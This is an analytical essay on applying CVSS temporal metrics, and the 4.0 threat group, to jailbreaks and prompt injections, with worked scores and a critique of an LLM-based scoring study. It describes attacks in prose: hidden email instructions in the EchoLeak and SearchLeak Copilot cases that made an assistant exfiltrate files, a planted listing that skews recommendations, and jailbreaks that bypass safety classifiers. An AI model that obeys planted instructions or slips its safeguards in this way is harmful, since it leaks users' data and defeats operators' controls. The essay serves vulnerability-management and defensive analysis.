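# Scoring jailbreaks and prompt injections over time with the CVSS temporal metrics

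## What the temporal metrics are, and what they would be scoring

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of flaws in software, hardware and firmware on a scale from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high, and scores of 9.0 or above as critical. FIRST, a US non-profit that helps computer security incident response teams, owns the system and publishes its specification. Anyone may use CVSS for free, but whoever publishes a score must also publish its vector string, a short line of text that records the value chosen for each metric, so that readers can check how the score was reached.

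Such a number is meant to help people decide which flaws to fix first. Vendors and researchers register publicly known flaws in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, and *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that disclosures had passed 100,000 by mid-November. Nobody can patch that many at once. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), a newsletter article for security practitioners, says CVSS gives vendors, security teams and regulators a common way to describe how bad a flaw is, but argues that the score alone is a poor guide to what to patch first.

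Most scores come from the organisation that maintains the flawed product, or from someone scoring on its behalf. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also scores flaws for its National Vulnerability Database (NVD), and until April 2026 it tried to cover every CVE entry. NIST (2026) dropped that goal after submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. It now analyses only entries that meet certain priority criteria, and it no longer routinely adds its own score when the submitter has supplied one. That leaves more of the scoring to submitters, who are often the vendors.

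### Three groups of metrics

CVSS version 3.1 sorts its metrics into three groups. The base group covers properties of a flaw that stay the same over time and for all users, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network and what a successful attack would expose. The Base Score assumes a reasonable worst case. The temporal group covers factors that change over time but are the same for all users, and the environmental group covers factors that differ between users.

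Suppose a web server's login page has a flaw. The base metrics reflect that a stranger on the internet could use it to read customer records. If somebody publishes a working attack on Tuesday and the vendor ships a patch on Friday, the temporal metrics change on both days. If one company runs the server on the open internet and another keeps it on an isolated test machine, each can adjust the environmental metrics to fit its own setup.

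There are three temporal metrics:

- Exploit maturity, which version 3.1 calls exploit code maturity, records how far anyone has got in developing, publishing or using a working way to exploit the flaw.
- Remediation level records whether the flaw has no fix, an unofficial workaround, a temporary fix from the vendor or a complete one.
- Report confidence records how sure one can be that the flaw exists and that its technical details are right.

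The three metrics appear in a vector string as, for example, E:U/RL:O/RC:C, which describes a flaw with an unproven exploit, an official fix and a confirmed report.

The temporal metrics exist because urgency rises as exploits appear and falls as patches ship. A flaw that only an expert could exploit becomes more dangerous once easy-to-use attack code is public, because unskilled attackers can then exploit it too. Most flaws have no patch when they first become public, and FIRST lowers the score in steps as workarounds and hotfixes give way to a permanent fix. Report confidence affects urgency because a vague report may turn out to be nothing, although confirming a flaw doesn't make the flaw itself worse. FIRST adds that this metric also gives some indication of how much technical knowledge is available to would-be attackers.

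Few people publish these values. FIRST acknowledges that vendors typically release only the base metrics, and *Vulnerability Metrics* states that NVD supplies neither the temporal metrics nor their successors in CVSS v4.0. FIRST's specification is not quite consistent about who should supply them. It first tells the users of a product to add temporal scores themselves, but later assigns the temporal metrics to vendors and bulletin analysts on the grounds that they usually have the best information. Who does the scoring hardly matters for ordinary software, because anyone can look up whether a patch exists, but it matters much more when only the vendor can see what it has changed.

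NVD warns that CVSS is "not a measure of risk". CVSS scores severity, which is how bad an attack would be, whereas risk also depends on how likely the attack is and what the victim has at stake. Of the three metric groups, the temporal group comes closest to measuring risk, since FIRST describes exploit maturity as a measure of the likelihood of attack.

The US government has recently moved its own patching away from CVSS and towards risk. In June 2026 CISA (2026), the federal cybersecurity agency, ordered other agencies to rank flaws by whether the affected system is open to the public, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), agencies have three days to deal with a flaw at the worst setting on all four,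 and until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new timelines. Known exploitation is close to what exploit maturity records, so the directive keeps one of the temporal group's main ideas without using the CVSS score.

### Two kinds of attack on a model

FIRST designed CVSS for flaws in software, hardware and firmware. The attacks people now want to score target AI models and mostly consist of ordinary language.

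A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Suppose a school instructs its tutoring chatbot to give hints but never full answers. A pupil asks it to play a story character who reads the answers aloud, and it does. Role-play is one of the standard families of technique in NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI (NIST, 2025).

What counts as a jailbreak depends on what the company wants to prevent. Some people try to get models to reveal their system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in July 2026 that it doesn't intend to prevent this and publishes its system prompts anyway. But a company may regard its system prompt as a commercial secret, as NIST points out, and would then consider the same output a breach.

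Prompt injection is the use of instructions hidden in content that an AI system reads to make it act against its user or operator. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a user who asks an AI to research apartments. The owner of one listing has planted text in it telling the AI to choose that apartment regardless of the user's preferences, so the user gets a worse recommendation. In a more harmful example from the same page, an attacker sends an email that gets an AI assistant to find the user's bank statements and share them.

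Prompt injection works, according to NIST, because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. It cannot reliably distinguish the web page it is supposed to summarise from the instructions it is supposed to follow. SQL injection, a decades-old attack, exploits a similar flaw to run text typed into a form as a database command.

The two attacks differ in who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the vendor's rules. In an injection, according to OpenAI's current explainer, the attacker is a third party, neither the user nor the AI. NIST notes that the victim is often the user.

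People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that he kept seeing "prompt injection" used to mean jailbreaking. Official definitions also blur the two. The security organisation OWASP treats jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection, according to Resilient Cyber, and NIST has a category of "direct" prompt injection in which the user is the attacker. The narrower usage, which reserves prompt injection for third-party attacks, is worth keeping because the victim of an injection wants a fix as much as the vendor does, while a jailbreaker will avoid the fix if possible, since it is meant to stop them.

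Whether it can be avoided depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the vendor's servers, and users reach it through a website, an app or an API (an interface that lets other software send it requests). The vendor can change the model for all users at once. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so the vendor can't change copies that have already been released. NIST adds that people who have the parameters can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and may then not need a jailbreak.

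Vendors of hosted models can also use a safety classifier, a separate AI system, usually smaller than the main model, that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent, so that fewer dangerous ones get past. Classifiers also make mistakes, and users can trick them. NIST warns that they may fail in the same places as the model they monitor. Their great practical advantage is how quickly vendors can update them. OpenAI says it can do this for its prompt injection monitors when it finds a new attack, which makes them a useful complement to training the model itself.

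### From report to fix

The temporal metrics are easiest to understand in light of how a software flaw is usually handled. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of vulnerability reports, describes this process as a series of phases. Somebody discovers a flaw and reports it privately to the vendor, who checks that the report is accurate and decides how urgent it is. The vendor then develops and tests a remedy, ideally a patch. The public learns of the flaw and the remedy together, and finally the people who run the software apply the remedy to their systems. CERT/CC cautions in an older edition of its guide that the phases can occur out of order or recur.

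The temporal metrics fit the life cycle of a vulnerability fairly well. Report confidence follows the vendor's checking of the report, remediation level follows work on the patch, and exploit maturity follows what researchers and attackers do in the meantime. No metric covers the last phase, when users install the patch. FIRST defines an official fix as a complete vendor solution that "is available", and a patch can be available for years while some systems remain without it. Verizon's 2026 breach report, as cited by the security company Tenable, found that organisations fully remediated only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before.

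Fixing a hosted model takes fewer steps because customers don't have to install anything. For example, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 when the US government placed export controls on it. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt the model past its safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. Over about two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government, Amazon and other partners. It also trained a new safety classifier to block the behaviour, then restored the model with that classifier in place.

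Anthropic's customers also could not turn down the new classifier, whose side effects, according to Anthropic, included more false alarms on routine coding and debugging. A company that runs its own servers can test a patch, find that it breaks something and put it off for a month.

Publication also has less purpose for hosted models. A software vendor has to announce a patch so that users know to install it, but the vendor of a hosted model can fix a weakness without telling anyone. It may not need an outside report to find the weakness, either. OpenAI, writing about the defences of its Atlas browser, describes finding new injection strategies internally before they appear in the wild and shipping mitigations for them. When all of this happens inside one company, an outsider who wants to fill in the remediation level must either take the vendor's word or try the technique again.

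The vendor and the operator are one company when someone chats with ChatGPT or Claude directly, but many products are another firm's software built around a hosted model. As NIST notes, a weakness in the model can then spread to every product that relies on it, and each product can add weaknesses of its own. For an injection, part of the remedy may lie with the operator, who decides what data the system can reach and whether it must ask before it spends money or sends an email. Those choices vary between deployments, so in CVSS they belong with the environmental metrics.

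Open-weight models follow something like the ordinary sequence. The vendor can confirm a report and release a better version, and honest operators may well upgrade, but a would-be jailbreaker can keep using the old copy, which is still vulnerable.

### Who would use the score

Anthropic argued for a common standard on the grounds that developers have no agreed way to decide which new jailbreaks to work on first, and governments have no agreed way to decide when to act. It cited CVSS as the kind of standard other areas of security already have, and the following month it published a draft scale of its own, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Whether the existing CVSS temporal metrics could help with these decisions depends on who is making them.

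A vendor with a queue of reports and limited staff wants to know whether a technique is already circulating or exists only in a private message from a researcher. It should be able to use exploit maturity to distinguish the two. After responding to a report, the vendor also wants to know whether it can move that report to the bottom of the queue. That depends on how well the fix holds up, which is harder to determine from a label.

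The temporal metrics are less useful to a bounty programme, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find. OpenAI pays for prompt injections when the researcher shows a realistic path to exposing user data. The programme sets its price once, early on, when the submitter has a working demonstration and the vendor has normally not yet built a fix. Exploit maturity and remediation level will therefore be much the same for nearly every submission. Report confidence could vary more, but the programme has to confirm the flaw before paying anyway. The price should depend on what the attack achieves, which the base metrics cover.

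A company that deploys somebody else's model, by contrast, can't repair it, so it most needs to know whether the technique is currently in use and whether the vendor has dealt with it. This helps it decide whether to temporarily switch off a feature or cut the system's access to customer records. It must then account for its own circumstances. Resilient Cyber gives the example of the same jailbreak being a very different event in a customer service chatbot than in a model with autonomous access to production infrastructure.

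A government deciding whether to act also needs most of this, in terms that both it and the vendor accept. It has to judge when to step in and, less obviously, when to step back. When it considers stepping back, the technique may be the same as when it was first reported, with only the defences changed. Remediation level is the only temporal metric meant to record that change.

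## How far the temporal formula can lower a score

In CVSS version 3.1, a complete fix from the vendor lowers a score by 5%, which is the most the remediation level metric can take off. The other two temporal metrics can each lower a score by only slightly more.

### The formula and its floor

FIRST defines the Temporal Score as a product of four numbers:

Temporal Score = Roundup (Base Score × exploit maturity × remediation level × report confidence)

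Each value a scorer can choose has a fixed weight of 1 or slightly less. Roundup rounds the result up to the next tenth, so 4.02 becomes 4.1 and 4.00 stays at 4.0.

| Exploit maturity | Remediation level | Report confidence |
|---|---|---|
| High: 1 | Unavailable: 1 | Confirmed: 1 |
| Functional: 0.97 | Workaround: 0.97 | Reasonable: 0.96 |
| Proof of concept: 0.94 | Temporary fix: 0.96 | Unknown: 0.92 |
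| Unproven: 0.91 | Official fix: 0.95 | |

A scorer can also leave a metric undefined, which gives it a weight of 1. This is the highest weight, so missing information counts as the worst case, and the temporal metrics can never raise a score above its base.

Multiplying the lowest weight in each column gives 0.91 × 0.95 × 0.92 = 0.795. A flaw with the maximum Base Score of 10.0 would therefore still score 7.95 if the exploit were only theoretical, the vendor had fully patched the flaw and nobody were sure it existed. That rounds up to 8.0, which still counts as high.

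In practice the floor is higher than that, because a vendor that has shipped a complete fix has normally confirmed the flaw. With a confirmed report, the lowest multiplier is 0.91 × 0.95 = 0.8645, which reduces a 10.0 to 8.7. A critical flaw can drop to the high band but no lower. An official fix alone moves a flaw from critical to high only if its base score was 9.3 or less.

The relative sizes of the weights are a little odd. Serious doubt about whether a flaw exists lowers the score by 8%, more than the 5% for a complete and permanent vendor fix. A temporary vendor fix lowers it by 4%, and an unofficial workaround by 3%.

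To set these numbers, the group at FIRST that maintains CVSS rated real vulnerabilities as low, medium, high or critical, then worked with the consultancy Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until the scores roughly matched. It didn't derive the numbers from data on attacks, and it accepted scores that missed the intended band by up to 0.5. An official fix lowers a score by 5%, which is at most 0.5, so its entire effect is within the error that FIRST accepted.

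### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. In June 2025 the startup Aim Security disclosed a prompt injection against Copilot that it named EchoLeak. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, described EchoLeak as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, one that didn't require the victim to click on anything.

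The attacker only had to send an innocent-looking email containing hidden instructions for Copilot, which scans a user's mail in the background. Copilot followed the instructions, pulled sensitive data from the company's internal files and hid where the instructions had come from.

Aim found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. According to Goldman, Microsoft tried to fix it in April, found more problems in May and took five months in all. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss called that very slow for a flaw of this kind. He said part of the delay came from finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining a new type of vulnerability to them. Aim did not publish its research until the fix was complete, and Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers.

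The CVE catalogue lists the flaw as CVE-2025-32711. The copy of that entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) shows that Microsoft gave the flaw a Base Score of 9.3 and a vector string ending in E:U/RL:O/RC:C, which means an unproven exploit, an official fix and a confirmed report. The first row of the table below uses those values, and the other rows show what the flaw would score in other circumstances.

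| Circumstances | Calculation | Temporal Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unproven exploit, official fix | 9.3 × 0.91 × 0.95 = 8.04 | 8.1 |
| Public proof of concept, official fix | 9.3 × 0.94 × 0.95 = 8.30 | 8.4 |
| Public proof of concept, temporary fix | 9.3 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 8.39 | 8.4 |
| Public proof of concept, no fix | 9.3 × 0.94 = 8.74 | 8.8 |

Once a proof of concept is public, temporary and official fixes give the same score after rounding. With an unproven exploit, the two scores would differ by 0.1. The formula would therefore have barely distinguished the April fix, which turned out to be incomplete, from the one Microsoft announced in June. The difference between them was surely the most important one for a company deciding in May whether to leave Copilot switched on.

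NVD gave EchoLeak a Base Score of 7.5, 1.8 points lower than Microsoft's, because it judged that an attacker could read data but not alter it, and that the harm stayed within the systems that one security authority controls. That difference is larger than the 1.2 points that Microsoft's temporal values take off, so two competent analysts' scores for the same flaw can differ by more than one analyst's scores before and after the fix. Applying Microsoft's temporal values to NVD's Base Score gives 6.5, which is only medium.

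Microsoft's temporal values also did not change with time. The change history in Genevois Informatique's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) shows that the vector already ended in E:U/RL:O/RC:C when the flaw was published on 11 June 2025. Vulners' *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) lists an exploit for the flaw on the code-sharing site GitHub, dated 27 June. Microsoft updated its part of the record as late as February 2026, and at some point it changed the weakness type from command injection to the broader category of injection. But the copy GCVE held in November 2026 still had the original temporal values.

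E:U looks out of date and 8.4 looks like the better score, because version 3.1 requires only that proof-of-concept code be available. A GitHub listing doesn't prove that the code works, and after June outsiders had no vulnerable version of Copilot to test it on. Microsoft can revise scores after publication. *CVE-2025-53771 Microsoft SharePoint Server Spoofing Vulnerability*, a repost of a set of Microsoft notices, includes one with updated CVSS scores for a related SharePoint flaw, although the changed metrics aren't identified.

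### Microsoft's other Copilot records

Microsoft deserves some credit for publishing temporal values at all, since few vendors do. However, the values hardly seem to vary.

Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, published in May 2026, describes a flaw found by one of the company's own researchers. The flaw has a Base Score of 7.5 and a Temporal Score of 6.5. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published the following month, covers CVE-2026-42824, which has a Base Score of 6.5 and a Temporal Score of 5.7. Both vectors end in E:U/RL:O/RC:C, as EchoLeak's does. Microsoft states that it has fully mitigated both flaws and that users don't need to do anything.

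Microsoft also chose E:U/RL:O/RC:C for an ordinary software flaw, a 2025 vulnerability in the Windows Hardware Lab Kit. According to the CERT.dk record, this testing tool had a password written into its code. Four records are too few to establish a rule, but nothing in them suggests that Microsoft treats these metrics differently when the product is an AI system.

The June 2026 flaw is better known as SearchLeak. Researchers at the security company Varonis chained three bugs so that a single click on a link to a real Microsoft address could expose a user's emails, calendar and files, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Varonis had a proof of concept but had not seen anyone use the attack. Microsoft's record lists a single revision, from 4 June, eleven days before that article appeared. If Varonis's demonstration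 counts as public exploit code, an update would raise the score only from 5.7 to 5.9, so it's understandable that a vendor would neglect the metric.

Second-hand copies of these scores can be wrong. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) gives SearchLeak a base score of 7.5, a Temporal Score of 5.7 and a vector that requires no action from the victim. These can't all be right, because a base of 7.5 with those temporal values yields 6.5. The 5.7 fits Microsoft's base of 6.5, which accounts for the victim's click. Since The Hacker News reports that NVD scored the flaw at 7.5, STAR Labs may have combined NVD's base with Microsoft's Temporal Score.

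TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* was more misleading. It reported that Microsoft had rated the flaw "10/10 critical" and urged readers to patch immediately. Microsoft had labeled the flaw critical on its own severity scale, which is separate from CVSS, but the CVSS score was medium and customers had nothing to patch.

### What version 4.0 changed

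A metric that almost always has the same value does little to help rank flaws. FIRST removed two such metrics, remediation level and report confidence, in CVSS version 4.0, released in November 2023. That version keeps exploit maturity and renames the temporal group the threat group. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* explains the removal only by noting in brackets that remediation level was "usually O" and report confidence "usually C". *All you need is exploit maturity*, by the security company Finite State, says more explicitly that scorers almost always set the two metrics to the same values.

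This seems to conflict with the version 3.1 specification, which describes the typical flaw as unpatched when it is first published. The likely explanation is that vendors who publish temporal values do so when they announce the fix, even though many flaws become public before a patch exists. Microsoft's Copilot records fit that pattern.

The security company Hive Pro (2023) accepted that remediation level doesn't measure threat but argued that FIRST should have moved it to the environmental group, because the existence of a fix still affects the overall risk. This is sensible for software that customers patch themselves, since some may have the patch and others may not. It is less useful for a hosted service, where customers don't differ in this way.

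The value being "usually O" also doesn't prove that the metric was useless. Nearly every flaw may get the same value because fixes are much alike, or because the form didn't let people record finer distinctions. The first explanation is often good enough for ordinary patches. But EchoLeak's first fix left problems behind and its last one, according to Microsoft, did not, which suggests that fixes to AI systems differ in ways worth recording.

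Exploit maturity now has three values: attacked, proof of concept and unreported. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) makes the customer responsible for choosing one based on reports about what attackers are doing. It recommends combining several sources because many are incomplete. If the customer has no reliable information, the calculation treats the flaw as already exploited by attackers. Version 3.1 also gave a missing value full weight, but version 4.0 is much more explicit that the published score is a worst case and that customers should lower it themselves. FIRST presents this as an answer to complaints that many Base Scores are too high.

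FIRST gave exploit maturity a larger effect to make that reduction worth the effort, and dropped the simple multiplication. FIRST says it sorted about 15 million possible combinations of metric values into 270 sets and asked experts to compare the sets in pairs. It then ranked the sets with the Elo algorithm, which is used to rank chess players, and fitted the ranking to the scale from 0 to 10. To score a flaw, a calculator looks up the number for its set and usually subtracts a small amount if the flaw is less severe than the worst in that set.

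Some flaws let a stranger easily take complete control of one system over the internet, with no account and no help from a user, without affecting any other system. The lookup table in FIRST's reference calculator gives such a flaw 9.3 if attackers are using it or nobody knows whether they are, 8.9 if there is only a proof of concept, and 8.1 if there is no report of either. The worst flaws in the same set also do slight harm to other systems, but the calculator subtracts nothing for the difference because no lower set exists on that measure. In version 3.1, exploit maturity alone could lower a 9.3 only to 8.5.

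The difference is bigger for a flaw that only exposes data, which is how NVD scored EchoLeak. In version 4.0, such a flaw starts at 8.7 and drops to 6.6 if there is no reported exploit, which moves it from high to medium. In version 3.1, it drops from 7.5 to 6.9 under the same condition.

But nothing in the threat group now records a fix. Under version 4.0, the exploit code that appeared in June 2025 would raise EchoLeak's score, and Microsoft's repair of the service wouldn't lower it. A vendor could mention the repair only in the supplemental metrics, a new and optional group that has no effect on the score. One of these, vulnerability response effort, records how hard it is for customers to make an initial response. Its lowest value is "low", so there is no value for cases where customers need do nothing. Another, provider urgency, is a colour the vendor chooses. Red is the most urgent,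 and "clear" means that the vendor sees no urgency and is publishing for information only. "Clear" would suit most of Microsoft's Copilot records.

Anyone who wants remediation to affect the score again could add it as an extension. FIRST allows other organisations to define new metric groups that adjust the score, provided they don't change the existing metrics and formulas.

### Whether so small a discount makes sense

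A repaired flaw can still score 8.1, which seems perverse. If the temporal metrics are meant to show how urgency changes, and a fix is the biggest change a flaw can undergo, then a 5% reduction for a fix appears inadequate.

Defenders of the formula can reply that CVSS measures severity. A flaw that lets strangers read a company's files is as bad for an unpatched company after the patch ships as before. Many companies stay unpatched for a long time, as Verizon's figures showed, and all of them see the same Temporal Score. If that score fell to 2.0 on the day the patch shipped, the companies that most needed the patch would have a good excuse not to install it.

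This is a decent argument for ordinary software, but if severity doesn't depend on whether a patch exists, the weight for an official fix should be 1, not 0.95. FIRST describes the temporal metrics as reflecting severity "at a specific point in time" and ties the reduction for a fix to falling urgency. The 5% reduction is better understood as a compromise between users who have the patch, whose score should be zero, and users who don't, whose score should not change. FIRST set the weight much closer to what suits the second group, which is probably the safer direction to err in.

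A hosted service has no second group of slow customers for a high score to protect. GCVE's copy of the EchoLeak record tags the product as exclusively hosted, and Microsoft's customers could neither delay the fix nor forget to install it. If the fix works, nobody is exposed, and 8.1 is the score of an attack that can no longer happen.

The appeal to severity supports only the Base Score. Microsoft says it published the EchoLeak entry for transparency and that users need take no action, according to the advisory text copied in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Someone who reads the entry for that purpose wants to know how bad the flaw was, and can learn that from the Base Score of 9.3. It's hard to see who would want the Temporal Score of 8.1, which is too low for the flaw that Aim found and far too high for Copilot after a complete fix.

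The environmental metrics can lower a CVSS score to zero. FIRST gives the example of a product that contains vulnerable code but never runs it, and so scores 0 for that flaw. By the same logic, each Copilot customer could record that EchoLeak now has no impact on its systems and get a 0. But every customer would have to make the same adjustment separately, relying on Microsoft's assurance and using metrics meant to capture how customers differ.

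The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, also run by FIRST, has trouble with hosted fixes too. It estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. About eight months after EchoLeak's disclosure, exploitDog showed an estimate of 0.65% for it. By 16 November 2026, the figure at GCVE was 7.2%, higher than for 94% of flaws, even though Microsoft had reported fixing the weakness before most people had heard of it.

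Perhaps the best argument for keeping a hosted flaw's score high is that the fix may be incomplete, as Microsoft's April attempt was. Gruss told Goldman that the basic flaw is that agents handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process", and that the long-term remedy is to redesign them. Anyone who accepts this should expect another variant of EchoLeak, and might find 8.1 quite reasonable. But the risk of an incomplete fix is a reason to doubt whether a particular fix should count as official. It doesn't make 0.95 the right weight, since the same weight would apply to a fix that stopped every attempt and to one that stopped half of them.

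## Whether a jailbreak has a base score to adjust

The temporal metrics only scale a flaw's Base Score. Many jailbreaks have a Base Score of zero, so their temporal score is also zero, whatever values the metrics take.

CVSS measures three kinds of harm. A flaw harms confidentiality if it lets people read what they shouldn't, integrity if it makes information untrustworthy (usually by letting someone alter it), and availability if it stops a system from working. If a flaw does none of these, FIRST sets its Base Score to 0, however easy the attack is.

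### Two worked scores

Suppose an attacker sends a company an email with hidden instructions, and the company's AI assistant obeys them by forwarding confidential mail to the attacker. The attack works reliably over the internet. The attacker needs no account, and nobody has to click on anything.

Suppose a user with an ordinary account gets a chatbot to explain how to make something dangerous. The chatbot reveals nobody's data, alters no files and keeps running normally.

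The version 3.1 formula combines the three harms into an impact figure, separately calculates how easy the attack is, and adds the two.

| Step | Injection that leaks mail | Jailbreak that yields dangerous text |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability | High, none, none | None, none, none |
| Combined harm | 1 − (0.44 × 1 × 1) = 0.56 | 1 − (1 × 1 × 1) = 0 |
| Impact | 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595 | 6.42 × 0 = 0 |
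| Exploitability | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887 | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.835 |
| Base Score | 7.482, rounded up to 7.5 | 0 |

The exploitability figures differ only because the jailbreaker needs an account, a requirement weighted 0.62 instead of 0.85. Under FIRST's rule, a flaw with no impact scores 0, so the jailbreak doesn't get the 2.9 that adding impact and exploitability would give it. The score is still 0 if the scorer declares that the harm spreads beyond the model's own system, because FIRST's separate impact formula for that case yields −0.218, which also counts as no impact.

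If someone publishes a proof of concept for the injection before a fix exists, the injection's Temporal Score is 7.1. The jailbreak's Temporal Score is 0 regardless of how many people know about it or whether the vendor has fixed it.

A score of 0 is right for a company that uses the chatbot to summarise contracts and wants to know what to patch first, because the company is no less secure after the jailbreak than before. FIRST lists threats to "life or property" among the things that CVSS doesn't cover but an organisation may want to consider. But vendors and governments worry about jailbreaks mainly because of what people might do with the output, which CVSS leaves out.

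Some jailbreaks have an ordinary security impact. Barlow (2026), in *Beyond CVSS*, an article for the bug bounty company Intigriti, describes a customer service chatbot that can look up orders. If a crafted prompt makes it return another customer's order, that breaches confidentiality and CVSS applies, whether one calls the prompt a jailbreak or an injection. The same prompt would score 0 against a chatbot with no access to orders.

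This makes it hard to give a Base Score to a technique rather than a product. FIRST tells scorers to assume the reasonable worst case across deployments, which for a general-purpose model might be an agent with access to a hospital's records, so nearly every jailbreak would score highly. But FIRST also tells scorers to count only outcomes they are confident an attacker can achieve, and only the access that the attacker gains. If an agent can open only the files its user was already allowed to open, a user who jailbreaks it gains no access.

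### Treating a bypassed safeguard as lost integrity

FIRST defines a high integrity impact as a total loss of integrity "or a complete loss of protection". A jailbreak defeats a model's protections, so a scorer could rate its integrity impact as high. The dangerous-text jailbreak would then have a Base Score of 6.5, which the temporal metrics could adjust.

The wording permits this, but the context doesn't support it. FIRST describes integrity as the trustworthiness and veracity of information, and its example of a complete loss of protection is an attacker who can modify any file the component protects. A jailbroken model gives users the text they asked for, which may be accurate. An integrity impact is easier to justify for prompt injection. When a planted instruction makes an assistant recommend the wrong apartment, somebody has tampered with the information the user receives.

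Even if a scorer accepts the reading, the score is of little use because it depends on how thoroughly the safeguard failed, not on what the safeguard was meant to prevent. A jailbreak that makes the school's tutoring chatbot give full answers scores 6.5, the same as one that extracts help with a weapon, because both defeat the safeguard completely. The only other option is a low integrity impact, for a partial bypass, which gives 4.3.

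### An attempt to score 56 attacks

The largest trial of this sort of scoring is in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, December 2024), which collected 56 attacks on language models, eight of each of seven types. Two of the types were white-box jailbreaks, in which the attacker has the model's parameters, and black-box jailbreaks, in which the attacker can only send prompts. The others were prompt injection, evading text classifiers, extracting data or models, inferring what was in the training data, and poisoning that data.

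They scored each attack with the CVSS 3.1 base metrics and with three other systems. DREAD, which originated at Microsoft, averages five ratings out of 10. The OWASP Risk Rating multiplies likelihood by impact. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree to assign a priority, such as "immediate" or "defer", instead of a number.

The researchers used three AI systems, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI, to do the scoring. They averaged the answers, checked the reasoning and questioned the models where it looked wrong. They justified using AI by arguing that human experts might need months or years to do the same work.

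The scores differed little between types of attack. Average CVSS scores by type ranged from 6.9 for evasion to about 8.2 for inference about training data, and 55 of the 56 attacks had the same CVSS attack vector, "network". In SSVC, the researchers counted 53 attacks at the proof-of-concept stage, which is unsurprising because most of the attacks came from research papers. They concluded that the existing systems are inadequate for attacks on language models and suggested adding, among other things, a measure of how often an attack succeeds.

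The conclusion may well be right, but the study is weak evidence for it. None of the 16 jailbreaks scored zero, because the models gave every one at least a low confidentiality impact and most an integrity impact too. GPT-4o at first rated the white-box jailbreaks as having no integrity impact. The researchers then asked it whether the attacks didn't target integrity, given that they involved "manipulation of gradients and embeddings", and it changed its answer. The question was leading, and its premise was weak for some of the attacks, because using a model's gradients to search for an effective string of text doesn't alter the model. All eight white-box jailbreaks ended up with a high integrity impact.

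The models' scores also conflicted between CVSS and OWASP. PAIR, a method that automatically finds jailbreaks for black-box models, has a high integrity impact and a low confidentiality impact under CVSS, but scores 1 out of 10 for integrity and 8 out of 10 for confidentiality under OWASP. The most likely explanation for this disagreement is that a jailbreak doesn't clearly cause any of the three harms.

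Four of the 16 jailbreak scores also don't match the vectors printed beside them because of arithmetic errors. Two attacks listed at 7.2 should score 5.8, one listed at 5.4 should score 3.7, and one listed at 7.1 should score 7.5.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested their method on nine ordinary software flaws with existing scores, and the models reproduced the whole CVSS vector for seven of them. But those flaws dated from 2014 to 2019, so the models may have seen the published scores in training. The test is also weak evidence about jailbreaks, for which no accepted scores existed.

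The lack of variation is hard to interpret. Averaging three scorers pulls results towards the middle, and individual CVSS scores in the study ranged from 5.3 (medium) to 9.3 (critical). Some of the variation also exists because the researchers requested it, since GPT-4o gave two attacks identical OWASP scores until they asked it for distinct ones. Similar attacks should get similar scores. Matching scores would count against CVSS if the jailbreaks had very different consequences, but the study had no independent measure of consequences.

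### Physical injury and other harms

Version 4.0 of CVSS allows for harm to people, but according to Barlow, its safety metric covers only predictable human injury that results from exploiting a technical flaw. An attacker who takes over an insulin pump or a factory robot can predictably hurt somebody, but dangerous text hurts somebody only if a reader understands it, obtains what it calls for, acts on it and succeeds. The metric would therefore cover a jailbroken model that controls the robot, but not a chatbot that writes scam emails or racist jokes.

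The safety values are also awkward to use. A vendor can record a risk of injury only in the supplemental metrics, which don't affect the score, so only customers can include it in the score, through the environmental metrics. A scorer who moves to version 4.0 for the safety values also loses the remediation level metric.

A more promising approach is to drop the three impact metrics and measure harm directly. Barlow recommends that bounty programmes do this for safety findings, rating them by the type of harm, the audience, the real-world exposure and the customer's own worst case, while keeping CVSS for security findings. Hateful language in marketing for a children's book would rate far higher than the same words on an internal page. Intigriti has an interest in the idea because it sells help with building such tables, but the example is convincing.

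Barlow wants a bank and an entertainment app to rate the same finding differently, so their ratings can't be compared. This approach works for deciding what one company should pay a researcher, but a government that wants to compare jailbreaks across several vendors needs a shared definition of harm, such as how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do.

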